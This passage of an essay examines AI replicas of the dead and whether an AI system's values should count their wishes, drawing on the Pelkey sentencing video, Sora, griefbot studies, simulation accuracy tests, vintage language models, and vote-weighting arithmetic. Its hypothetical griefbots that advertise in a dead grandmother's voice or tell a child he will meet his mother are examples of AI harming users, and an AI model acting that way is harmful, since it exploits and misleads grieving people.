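The court's reasoning seems to allow that, and the change matters more than Wales suggests. She was her brother's proxy in 2025 and would be again. A judge who hears a sister say "Chris would have forgiven you" naturally asks how she knows and what she wants from the hearing, but he is less likely to ask when the words come from a replica of her brother. Pelkey's own written statement was better evidence of his character than either version of the script, because he chose the words.

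The ruling protected Horcasitas's right to a fair sentencing. It did not find that Wales misrepresented her brother, and nobody in either court had the job of defending Pelkey against a mistaken account of his views. Wales may well have been right about him. Her family wanted the maximum sentence, so a message of forgiveness was not an obvious thing for them to invent. But she also wanted to move the judge, and such a message might do that, accurate or not.

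### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

Wales at least knew the person she was writing for. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app that let anyone make and share short AI-generated videos. Its users could invent speech for famous people who had died long before the users were born.

Sora required living people to opt in before their likeness could appear, but at first it had no rule for the dead. A living person opted in by recording a "cameo", a sample of their face and voice, and could decide who was allowed to use it. OpenAI made an exception for historical figures, who couldn't record one. A star who refused to make a cameo was therefore protected only until she died, after which the app might treat her as a historical figure.

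Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech and wrestling with Malcolm X. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz called the use of her father's image deeply disrespectful. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father and said it wasn't what he would want. King's daughter Bernice agreed and asked people to stop making videos of her father too. The restriction in Williams's trust applied to his foundation but not to members of the public using an app.

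OpenAI initially said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block their likenesses. On October 16, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company had paused videos of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards. King had died 57 years earlier, so the company was no longer limiting the option to recent deaths. It acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likenesses. Estates and other authorized representatives could opt out.

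This was an improvement for King, but an opt-out works only after somebody notices the videos and complains. By then thousands of people may have watched and copied them. An opt-out also depends on the estate to represent the dead person's wishes. In 2018 the managers of King's intellectual property allowed Ram Trucks to use one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement. Elsewhere in the sermon, King criticized advertisers for persuading people to buy cars they can't afford. The estate was entitled to license the recording, but its approval is poor evidence that King would have approved.

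People without an estate had less protection. Suppose a poet died in 1890 without children, and users made videos of her praising a politician she would have despised. A scholar who had spent thirty years on her letters could report individual videos like any other user, but wouldn't be an authorized representative and so couldn't opt out on her behalf. A distant heir might be able to opt out for her, even without having read her poems.

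The grandmother who left a diary was safer on Sora than the poet because the model had no information about her. At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of pictures showing realistic people, so her grandson couldn't just upload a photograph of her. She would lose this protection if a company allowed such uploads.

Giving families more control also lets them block satire and criticism, not just demeaning videos like those of King making monkey noises. OpenAI could have removed only the videos that demeaned King, but it would have had to judge each one. Pausing all videos of him was easier and didn't require anyone to decide what he would have found acceptable.

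OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. Other companies that offer video generators must choose between asking permission before depicting a dead person, allowing depictions until someone complains, and allowing all depictions. If the dead person's wishes are what matters, waiting for complaints is hard to justify when nobody is left to complain on that person's behalf.

### Generative ghosts

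Wales wrote every word of her brother's statement, and a Sora user at least chose what King would do in a video. Conversational replicas give living people less control because a language model composes each answer during the conversation.

In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker define a "generative ghost" as an AI agent that represents a dead person and can produce new content, rather than only repeating what the person said or wrote. By this definition the Pelkey video wasn't a generative ghost, because it could only play the script.

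The definition excludes some earlier memorials. Marina Smith, a British Holocaust educator who died in 2022, recorded answers to many questions before her death. At her funeral, mourners asked questions and software played the recording that fitted best. The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a chatbot from the papers of his father Fredric, a conductor who died in 1970, and it answered only with sentences that Fredric had written. Unlike Smith, who chose her words for this purpose, Fredric wrote for other readers, so one of his sentences might mislead when it answered a question he had never considered.

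Morris and Brubaker describe several choices in designing a ghost. Someone may set up her own ghost while she is alive, or other people may make one after she dies. The ghost may speak in the first person as if it were the dead person, which they call reincarnation, or speak about her in the third person, which they call representation. It may stay fixed at the date of her death or keep developing as it takes in new information.

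The Arizona court's objection applies mainly to reincarnation. A ghost that told the grandson "your grandmother wrote that nobody should publish this, and she mentioned your aunt's feelings twice" would keep her opinions separate from somebody's interpretation of them, and he could look up both passages. If a first-person ghost answered "I'd rather you didn't, dear" in her style, he couldn't tell what she wrote from what the model guessed. Morris and Brubaker expect first-person ghosts to make it easier for bereaved people to treat the system as the dead person, which may comfort some and harm others.

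A developing ghost is even harder to check. Suppose the grandmother's ghost learned about twenty years of family news and then said she no longer minded publication. This change would resemble the extrapolation in CEV, but the model's output would be the family's only evidence that the news would have changed the real grandmother's mind in that way. Experiments on living people can test how accurately systems predict a real person's answers.

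Morris and Brubaker also discuss how ghosts could harm the people they represent, for example by revealing secrets or inventing statements that damage their reputations. A bereaved person could suffer a second loss if the company that runs the ghost closes. But someone who makes her own ghost may take comfort in leaving advice for her children, and descendants who never met her may get to know her.

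In an early case, Eugenia Kuyda, who ran an AI company, trained a chatbot on thousands of text messages written by her friend Roman Mazurenko, who was killed by a car in Moscow in 2015. She released it to the public in 2016. People who knew him reacted differently. His mother was grateful for it, while his father found it harder and noticed that it sometimes gave wrong answers. Some of his friends refused to use it. Mazurenko had written the messages to particular friends, not to the public, and nobody could ask him whether he approved.

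### What users report and what goes unreported

For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. Some used them to simulate the person who had died, and others used them as a listener, a friend or a kind of therapist. They valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged, and the researchers found little sign that the chatbots had made them withdraw from other people.

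This is useful evidence against the simple prediction that a replica will trap people in grief. But the ten participants had chosen to use a chatbot, which would have excluded people who found the idea repellent, so we can't infer from them how it would affect most mourners. The researchers also had no similar group without a chatbot, so they couldn't separate its effects from those of time. Above all, the interviews concern the living, and a widow may sleep better after talking to a replica of her husband even if he would have hated the idea.

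The publicized cases are even less representative. Reporters covered Pelkey because his family did something new in public, and they covered King because he is famous and his daughter has a large audience. If a woman privately made a chatbot from her father's emails and deleted it after a week, nobody wrote about it. We also wouldn't expect a news story about a replica that said exactly what the dead person would have said, because nobody would have a reason to complain. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often replicas misrepresent people, how many of the dead would have objected, or whether most families regret making them.

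A single case can still disprove a general claim. The court case gives reason to doubt that labelling a replica as AI will stop a trained judge from treating it as the victim's testimony. The Sora videos show that users don't always treat the dead respectfully when a company leaves the choice to them.

### Consent from both the dead person and the user

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, two researchers at Cambridge, propose a stricter rule in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). They argue that a replica should have the consent of both the person it imitates and the people who will use it. They distinguish these two groups from whoever holds the person's data after the death.

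They explain the reasons with three invented products. In one, a woman uploads her grandmother's messages to a free service and enjoys talking to the replica. When the trial ends, the replica starts recommending a food delivery company in her grandmother's voice, and she feels she has helped humiliate her grandmother. In another, a dying mother leaves a replica to comfort her eight-year-old son, and it begins to talk as if they will soon meet in person. In the last, an elderly father secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a replica of himself. One of his children ignores it and gets a stream of emails in his voice. The other talks to it, becomes exhausted, and feels guilty about wanting to stop. The contract their father signed doesn't let them suspend it.

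The father consented but his children didn't, so a rule that protected only the dead would make things worse for the children. Even if the dead have standing, their wishes about replicas have to be weighed against the interests of the people who receive the messages. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would let users end the relationship with a replica, and they suggest that companies offer a respectful way to retire it, such as a digital funeral. They also want to restrict interactive replicas to adult users.

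A practical objection to requiring consent is that almost everyone who has died so far died before they could have given it. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid any replica of King, even a museum exhibit that his children had approved and that used only his published speeches. The paper acknowledges that a complete ban on replicas of people who never consented may be unworkable, and suggests that services at least ask customers whether they ever talked to the dead person about how that person would like to be remembered. This check is much weaker, because customers can answer however they like, but it makes them consider the dead person's wishes before they build a replica.

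Consent also has to cover what the replica is used for. Smith knew every answer mourners would hear because she had recorded it. Someone who agrees to a replica for her grandchildren hasn't agreed to let it endorse a candidate or address a judge. Even if Pelkey had once told his sister he would love to have an AI version of himself, that wouldn't mean he wanted it to comment on the sentence of the man who later shot him. The more freely a system can produce new statements, the weaker a general permission is as evidence that the person would have accepted any particular one.

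Who counts as a user is less clear when a replica addresses an audience. Horcasitas hadn't agreed to hear from an imitation of the man he killed, and his lawyer learned about it only when it started playing. Courts often make defendants listen to things they would rather not hear, so requiring his consent would go too far. But advance notice would have given his lawyer time to prepare an objection. For a private replica, the user's consent is easier to obtain and withdraw.

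The grandson with the diary could consent for himself, but his grandmother left no sign that she would accept being imitated, and her note suggests that she cared about her privacy. Before he could ask a replica of her whether to publish the diary, he would need her permission to build one.

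## Tests: how well a dead person's values can be inferred

Suppose the grandmother had left permission for a replica. Before her grandson relied on its answer about the diary, he would want to know how often such systems answer as the person would have. She can't correct its mistakes, and a wrong answer in her style may sound as convincing as a right one.

Doctors have the same problem with patients who can no longer make decisions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why nobody can be sure that a prediction of such a patient's wishes is correct. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she may die without regaining capacity. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. The usual workaround is to ask people who can still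 answer what they would choose in hypothetical cases, and see whether someone else can predict their choices.

To test inferences about the dead, researchers can do the same with living volunteers, or hide part of what a dead person wrote and have a system predict it from the rest. But volunteers can answer whatever a researcher asks, while the dead left only what they happened to write and others happened to keep. Hidden pages can test a system only on subjects the person wrote about, and if the person was famous, those pages may have been in the system's training data.

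### Simulating people who can check the answers

The best-known test on living people is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and told it to answer as that person.

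*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) specifies that the first version's accuracy was 85% of the participants' own consistency, though people often quote it as 85% accuracy. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and adding several comparisons. These are the results for the General Social Survey:

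| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the individual, scores 59.3%. Participants' own consistency is 79.5%, so this method already reaches 75% of it. We learn more by measuring how much of the gap between the two scores each method closes. The interview closes half of the gap, and the interview and survey together close two thirds.

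The short self-description gave the model almost no information beyond what most people think, so an obituary may also be too little to reconstruct a person from. But a system may not need much text if the text covers the right subjects. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words on average, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The full interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

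The simulations did worse at predicting what people would do with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the most information was off by 0.29 on average when predicting participants' choices in the games. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. A replica built from what someone said about herself may reproduce her stated values but predict her actions poorly, as it might for Baum's environmentalist who drives fast.

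Other researchers have reached similar scores with questionnaires instead of interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one set of "digital twins", each built from a real person's earlier answers, averaged 71.7% accuracy, or about 87.7% of human consistency. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can infer people's personalities from text they wrote, which is closer to working from a dead person's letters than using a questionnaire would be. In many cases the predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. According to the paper, a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. If most people score about 3 out of 5 for extraversion,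 a model that answers 3 for everyone will have a small average error but be badly wrong about people who score 1 or 5. The same thing would happen with moral views, so a model could attribute the views of a dead dissenter's neighbours to her.

### Relatives and algorithms predicting patients' choices

When a patient can't decide, doctors in many countries ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that tested how accurate such predictions are. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in various situations, for example in a coma after a major stroke. They asked each patient's surrogate, usually a relative, to predict the answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses.

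*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than legally assigned ones, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of studies about dementia and other cognitive impairment, found a median accuracy of 71%. In one study it includes, of 50 pairs, surrogates who had talked to the patient about treatment predicted much better, so the evidence on discussion is mixed.

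*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means a coin toss between accepting and refusing treatment, but a coin toss is a low standard. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, someone who predicts refusal for every patient will be right 70% of the time without having met any of them. A daughter who is right 68% of the time may therefore add nothing to what a survey of strangers would show.

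Surrogates may make some of these errors even when they know what the patient would want. In one study, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on what the patient would have preferred. A daughter may know that her father would refuse the ventilator and still want him to have it. A relative who writes the script for a replica could similarly know what the dead person would have wanted and still want something else.

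Algorithms can make such predictions too. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to build what it calls the first proof of concept for a machine-learning predictor. The predictor was accurate up to 70.6% of the time, which its developers consider at least as good as typical human surrogates. It used survey data rather than personal writing. Earp and colleagues want to train a language model on each patient's own writing and records, but as of April 2026 they had not finished a detailed prototype.

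Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model would fail either way. If the patient's records show what she wanted, the family can read them, with more context than the model would preserve. If the records don't show this, the model will give a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The grandmother's note fits the first case, since nobody needs a replica to learn that she didn't want the diary published. Her view of replicas may fit the second.

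The dilemma leaves out cases where a person never stated her view on a question but said enough for somebody to infer it. Park's interviews suggest such cases are common. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Similarly, if a woman burned her own letters and was furious when a cousin published his father's, we can infer something about what she would want done with her diary, even if she never mentioned it. Still, her family would need only a system that pointed them to the two incidents, not an imitation of her.

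### Imitating Daniel Dennett

The philosopher Daniel Dennett left far more evidence of his views than most people do. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues further trained GPT-3, now a very old model, on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, then asked people to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

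The 25 experts on Dennett who took part picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach about 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. One of these asked whether we could build a robot that has beliefs, a subject he had written a great deal about. Some of the model's answers on other subjects, including animals, were badly wrong.

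This experiment measured whether experts could recognize Dennett's answers, not whether the model represented his views correctly. A model's answer could state his position accurately but fool nobody because the prose was clumsy, or it could get his position wrong and still sound just like him. A better test of his values would have been to ask Dennett whether he agreed with each answer. The researchers could have done this because he was alive, which was one attraction of choosing him over Kant, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. Dennett died in 2024, so anyone who repeats the experiment with a stronger model can reuse his ten answers but can't ask him new questions.

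### Models trained only on old text

A replica of one person needs that person's writing. Someone who wants to consult the dead in general, as Chesterton did, might instead train a model on everything that survives from before a certain date. Researchers call such a model a vintage or historical model. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes attempts to reconstruct what people in the past believed.

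In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a language model from scratch on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They used software to turn images of the pages into text and filtered out later material, which left 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained model could continue a passage but not hold a conversation. To teach it to converse without picking up modern attitudes from chatbot transcripts, they made questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They still used Claude, a current model, to grade its practice answers, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour in anachronistic ways. After this training, an earlier version spoke in numbered lists, like a web article.

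Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They taught their model to converse using examples in which each reply could use only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents similar models for Polish text from before 1918.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can represent the past, using 866 questions written from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. The answers come from the texts, so this is a version of hiding what dead people wrote. One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The expected answer is the one that Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way themselves. An answer that credited Macaulay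 would repeat a view found in an 1882 report for the colonial government.

On questions that required writing a passage like this one, the researchers set the scale so that authentic passages scored 90 on average. The best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26. The conversational version of Levine's vintage model scored 32.9. The best modern model therefore imitated the past better than the vintage one, although the vintage model assigned the real passages a higher probability than other open models did. GPT-5.6's result is a change from the previous year, when Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write convincingly in the style of the period.

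Some of what the models get right is specific to the person's social position. GPT-5.4's score on these questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it was given the wrong description of the person answering. But even the best models tend to exaggerate how the past differed from the present. They add "thees" and "thous" where nobody would have used them, and can make women absurdly pious. A designer who used such a model to survey the dead would think them more foreign than they were, and might exclude them for opinions the model had overstated.

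### How later text gets in

A model trained on old text is useful as evidence of past values only if its training data contains nothing from later. Levine and colleagues tried to filter out later material, but an early version of their model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The full version can describe some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Later material can get in when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a book or when an old book has a modern introduction. Newer AI systems also sometimes insert modern facts when they transcribe scanned pages.

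Luo and colleagues found that later text can also get in through misdated journals. A library may date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so a journal founded before 1913 can bring in issues from half a century later. They traced their model's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a source. When they tested their models on events after 1913, fewer than 1% of the answers showed knowledge of the event. This low rate is encouraging, but it partly reflects how little the models recall in general. The best of them gave a fully correct account of only 6.2% of the events from *before* 1913.

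Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had more trouble with Chinese books. A common method of dating them produced a collection that in effect stopped at 1644 but included twentieth-century material. Liu built a better collection with a cutoff of 1840, but an audit still found later text in it. None of the tests Liu ran on the finished model revealed that text, so a model can pass such tests even if it was trained on text from after the cutoff.

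Leaked facts are easy to detect, because anyone can look up when a law was passed. Luo and colleagues point out that social values from after the cutoff could also leak in, and that these are much harder to detect. If a model with a 1913 cutoff gives answers that are slightly too tolerant of divorce, we can't tell whether it learned this from a liberal writing in 1910 or from a misdated 1960 magazine.

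People may believe these models anyway. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Levine's vintage model or a modern one, then predict that model's moral judgements. Those who used the vintage model became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to the model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

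### An official and a labourer in 1817

Even a perfectly dated collection contains only what people wrote down and others kept. Consider two men in Jamaica in 1817, a secretary to the governor and an enslaved man who cuts cane on a plantation. The secretary drafts dispatches to London, writes to his brother, keeps a diary and publishes a pamphlet on the sugar duties. Suppose half a million of his words survive.

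The labourer appears in the register of enslaved people that the colony compiled that year. His entry, perhaps ten words written by someone else, gives his name, age and colour, and whether he was born in Africa. If he ever stood trial, a clerk may have taken down part of what he said, but he would have been choosing his words for people who could have him flogged or hanged.

A model could learn a lot about the secretary, including how his opinion of the sugar duties changed. To answer as the labourer, it would have to rely mostly on what men like the secretary wrote about labourers, and the secretary may have assured his brother that the slaves were contented. More than 300,000 people were enslaved in Jamaica at the time, far outnumbering the white colonists, so a model that reflected the surviving writing would present the views of a small minority as those of the majority.

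Luo's collection shows the same imbalance on a larger scale. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of it. Records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London, which sometimes preserve poor people's speech, make up 0.07%, and debates in Parliament make up five times as much. Underwood and colleagues looked for neglected voices, including the autobiography of a man who had been enslaved, but they acknowledge that any test built on published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites.

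Designers could try to correct this by giving more weight to the few surviving accounts by enslaved people. Pollsters do something similar when too few young people answer a survey, and it works if the ones who answered resemble the ones who didn't. People who published accounts of their enslavement had usually escaped or gained their freedom. They had learned to write or found someone to write for them, and many hoped to persuade their readers to oppose slavery. Counting each of them a thousand times would amplify what they chose to tell those readers, but we still wouldn't know what the man in the register thought about anything else.

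We can still be confident about some of his wishes, such as that he would rather have been free, but we infer this from what we know about people in general and don't need a language model to do it. To count his views, an AI system would need to know things like how he wanted his family to bury him, which god he prayed to and what he thought his neighbours owed one another. No improvement in the model will recover these from ten words.

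### Predicting an answer and extrapolating one

Every test so far measures whether a system can reproduce an answer that somebody gave, or would have given at the time. A designer might instead want to know what a dead person would think now if she knew what has happened since. The extrapolation step in CEV requires this and more. Medical ethics has a modest version of the same question. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the usual standard for deciding on a patient's behalf into a prediction of what she would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that we should act on that prediction, so somebody could accept the prediction and reject the moral claim.

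The two kinds of answer can differ widely. A system might report that the sister who died in 1951 disapproved of unmarried couples living together. That would match every letter she left, but she might have changed her mind if she had lived through the more than seventy years since, as her surviving sister did. Medical research suggests that such changes are common and hard to foresee. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways nobody could have predicted.

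Researchers could test extrapolation on people who left long records. They might give a system everything a woman wrote before 1950, tell it the news of the next twenty-five years, ask it to predict her opinions in 1975, and compare its predictions with her letters from that year. The predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming either that she never changed her mind or that she changed as much as the rest of her generation. Even then, the test would show only that the system had predicted how one person's opinions actually changed, because nobody has left letters written under CEV's idealized conditions.

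The choice of model also becomes harder. When we want to know what someone thought in 1913, any later text is contamination. To extrapolate her views, we have to add later facts without adding later values, which would replace her opinions with ours. A modern model has learned both from the same documents. Luo and colleagues suggest telling vintage models, which have learned neither, about "future" events to see how they react. But someone living today has to write the account of those events, and it will be hard to summarize how divorce law changed, for example, without implying whether the change was for the better.

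The grandson needs an extrapolation too. He wants to know whether his grandmother would relent now that everyone in the diary is dead. If he hid half of its pages and a replica predicted them almost perfectly, that wouldn't answer his question, because she wrote every page while at least some of those people were alive.

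## Calculation: what different ways of counting the dead would do

Suppose a system could work out what every dead person wanted. Its designers would still have to decide how much those wishes should count when they set the system's general rules, such as how it handles private papers. They could choose from at least five designs:

1. Living-only votes: the dead have no votes, but the living can vote to protect them.
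2. Equal votes: everyone who has ever lived has one vote.
3. Fading votes: the dead vote, but each vote loses weight as time passes after the voter's death.
4. Proxies: the dead have no votes, but someone has the job of speaking for them.
5. Protected wishes: the dead have no votes, but the system respects wishes they recorded about their own bodies, private papers, names and likenesses.

### How many votes the dead would have

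*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the demographic research organization PRB, estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. It starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, estimates how the population grew, and applies an assumed birth rate to each period. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the living at 8.2 billion. That leaves about 109 billion dead, or 13 for every living person. If each person, living or dead, had one vote, the living would have about 7% of the total. A rule that everyone alive opposed would still pass with the support of 54% of the dead.

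The number of people who have ever lived is uncertain because no population data exist for more than 99% of human history. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates about 93 billion by counting from 50,000 years ago, and more than 140 billion by applying a cruder method to the same data. The living would have 9% of the votes on the lower estimate and 6% on the higher one.

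Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) estimates that a little over 50 billion of the people born before 1850 died in childhood. If designers gave no votes to them or to the quarter of living people who are under 15, the living would have about 10% of the votes. PRB estimates that 55 billion people were born before the year 1, so about half of the dead voters were born before then, and hardly any of them left any writing.

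Fading votes give these people almost no weight. Suppose a vote loses half its weight every *h* years after the voter dies, so that someone who died *t* years ago has 2^(−t/h) of a vote. If *D* people die every year, and always have, the votes of all the dead add up to:

W = D × h / ln 2

With 60 million deaths a year and a half-life of 30 years, W is about 2.6 billion votes. The living have 8.2 billion, so the dead have 24% of the total. A half-life of 10 years gives them about 10%.

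Sixty million is close to the current figure, since Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, report 63 million deaths in 2025. But it is too high for the past. Statistics Times (2025), which uses United Nations data, gives 46 million for 1962. We can make a better estimate by taking PRB's births for each period and subtracting population growth. This gives about 50 million deaths a year from 1850 to 2000, and between 22 and 36 million a year from the year 1 to 1850. The correction matters most for long half-lives:

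| Half-life of a vote | Dead voters' share, assuming 60 million deaths every year | Dead voters' share, using estimated past deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 9% |
| 30 years | 24% | 22% |
| 95 years | 50% | 44% |
| 130 years | 58% | 50% |

These shares will also change over time. Statistics Times reports a projection of 123 million deaths in 2100. A half-life of 30 years would then give the dead more than a quarter of the votes.

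### When the dead could block a change

Suppose 90% of the dead and 10% of the living favour a rule against marrying outside one's religion. If the dead have a share *d* of the votes, the rule receives 0.9*d* + 0.1(1 − *d*) of the total, which is more than half exactly when *d* is more than half. The rule would therefore pass if the half-life were longer than about 95 years, assuming steady deaths, or about 130 years on the better estimate.

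If the dead and the living had equal votes, the rule would win 84% of them. Even if everyone born from now on opposed it, opponents would need about 600 years, at today's 132 million births a year, to outvote its supporters and repeal it.

Even with a shorter half-life, the dead can decide closer disputes. If the half-life is 30 years, the rule fails when 10% of the living support it but passes when 39% do, so the dead could overrule a living majority of up to 61%.

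These calculations assume that 90% of the dead agree no matter when they died. But someone who died in 2015 probably has more in common with the living than someone who died in 1815 does. If votes fade with a half-life of 30 years, people who died within the last 30 years hold more than half of the dead's voting weight, so fading votes would probably block less change than the example suggests. The calculations also leave out how strongly people care.

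Slowing change can be useful. If a government spent ten years persuading its citizens that a minority deserved no rights, the campaign would not change the views of people who had already died. But votes for the dead would also have slowed the abolition of slavery. Designers who want to block only bad changes have to decide which changes are bad, and they could then write that judgement into the rules without giving the dead votes.

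Protected wishes interfere much less with moral change, because one person's wish about her own body doesn't affect other people's marriages. But some wishes are about both a person's own affairs and the treatment of others. If a woman leaves her letters to a library on condition that no Catholic ever reads them, her wish is about her private papers but also about how the library should treat Catholics. Designers would need a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to respect a refusal that applies to everyone and ignore one that singles out a group.

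### Counting the same view more than once

One argument for counting only the votes of the living is that the dead already influence those votes, because they taught the living many of their beliefs. If a woman passed her strict views on marriage to her four children, and she still has a vote after she dies, there are five votes for what began as one person's opinion.

Whether this is a problem depends on why we are holding a vote. If the reason is that each person is entitled to a say, it isn't a problem, since a living mother and four children who agree with her also get five votes. But one of the reasons Baum discusses for consulting society is that a crowd may judge better than an individual. Opinions that people copied from each other are then weaker evidence than opinions they reached independently, so we may learn little more from the five votes than from one, whether or not the mother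 is alive.

Inherited values are also an unequal substitute for votes, because they favour people whose children survived and whose communities lasted. A couple whose children all died young, or whose village was destroyed in a war, may have passed on almost none of their values.

A more serious problem is that the colonial secretary in Jamaica would already influence a model trained on his letters, so equal votes would count him twice. The system would also have to infer the enslaved labourer's vote largely from what men like the secretary wrote. This would let the secretary influence the result a third time, while the labourer's own opinions might not influence it at all. Designers can't easily correct for this, because it is hard to measure how much any one author has shaped a model's values.

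Counting only the votes of the living would leave the influence of the training text unchanged. Proxies could bring back some double counting. If the aunt wants the family to respect the grandmother's note and a proxy argues for the same thing, that concern is counted twice. Protected wishes avoid this because nobody adds them to a total. The note would have the same force however many relatives agreed with it.

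### Killing opponents and inventing voters

In his paper on manipulation, Baum lists ways to bias an AI system that takes its values from society. Designers can give standing only to their allies or measure people's values with loaded questions. Once the system is running, outsiders can kill their rivals or force them to assimilate.

Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first country builds a powerful system that follows the values of all living people. The second kills everyone in the first, and the system then follows the killers' values. If only the living have standing, the system has counted everyone correctly. Baum concludes that the objection to the killing must come from existing law or from an ethical theory that doesn't depend on the vote.

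Votes for the dead would reduce the reward for such an attack. Ignoring all other births and deaths, suppose the first country has 100 million people and the second has 60 million. If only the living have votes, the killings raise the attackers' share from 37.5% to 100%. If the dead have equal votes, the victims keep their 100 million votes and their majority. Fading votes would delay the reward without removing it. With a half-life of 30 years, the victims would keep their majority for about 22 years, until their votes had faded to 60 million. With a half-life of 10 years, they would keep it for only about 7 years.

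Even equal votes can't replace the descendants the victims would have had. Baum suggests that without genocide, Indigenous peoples might now be a large majority in the Americas, although imported diseases make the number hard to estimate. Society's aggregate values might also be different, because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. He argues that a system that takes no account of this violence effectively accepts that "might makes right". Fading votes would hardly change that, because with a half-life of 30 years, someone killed in 1600 would now have about one nineteen-thousandth of a vote. Under Hubinger's two-stage version of CEV, the living could include the victims but wouldn't have to.

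Votes for the dead also create a new opportunity for fraud. Baum warns that if AI systems had votes, someone could mass-produce voters by copying software. A dead voter would in practice also be software, because a model would predict what that person wanted. Someone could cheat by changing the predictions, without adding false names to the electorate. Assigning the wrong view to 1% of the dead would move 1.1 billion votes, equal to the votes of 13% of living people. Tests on living volunteers give us no reason to expect an error rate as low as 1%, even from honest designers.

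Forging a protected wish would achieve much less, since a forged note from the grandmother could at most keep her diary unpublished. Hiding a real wish is the greater danger, because the grandson could leave her note out when he photographs the pages.

One remedy Baum suggests is to combine voting with a standard that votes can't change. For example, a system could mainly maximize the well-being that people experience, and let society decide wherever this would reduce well-being only slightly. That would discourage mass killing, but it wouldn't protect the dead, because they experience nothing. Designers who wanted to protect them could let the living vote on most questions while exempting certain recorded wishes. They would have to defend that exemption on its merits, since they couldn't claim that the vote had produced it.

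### What guardians for future generations have achieved

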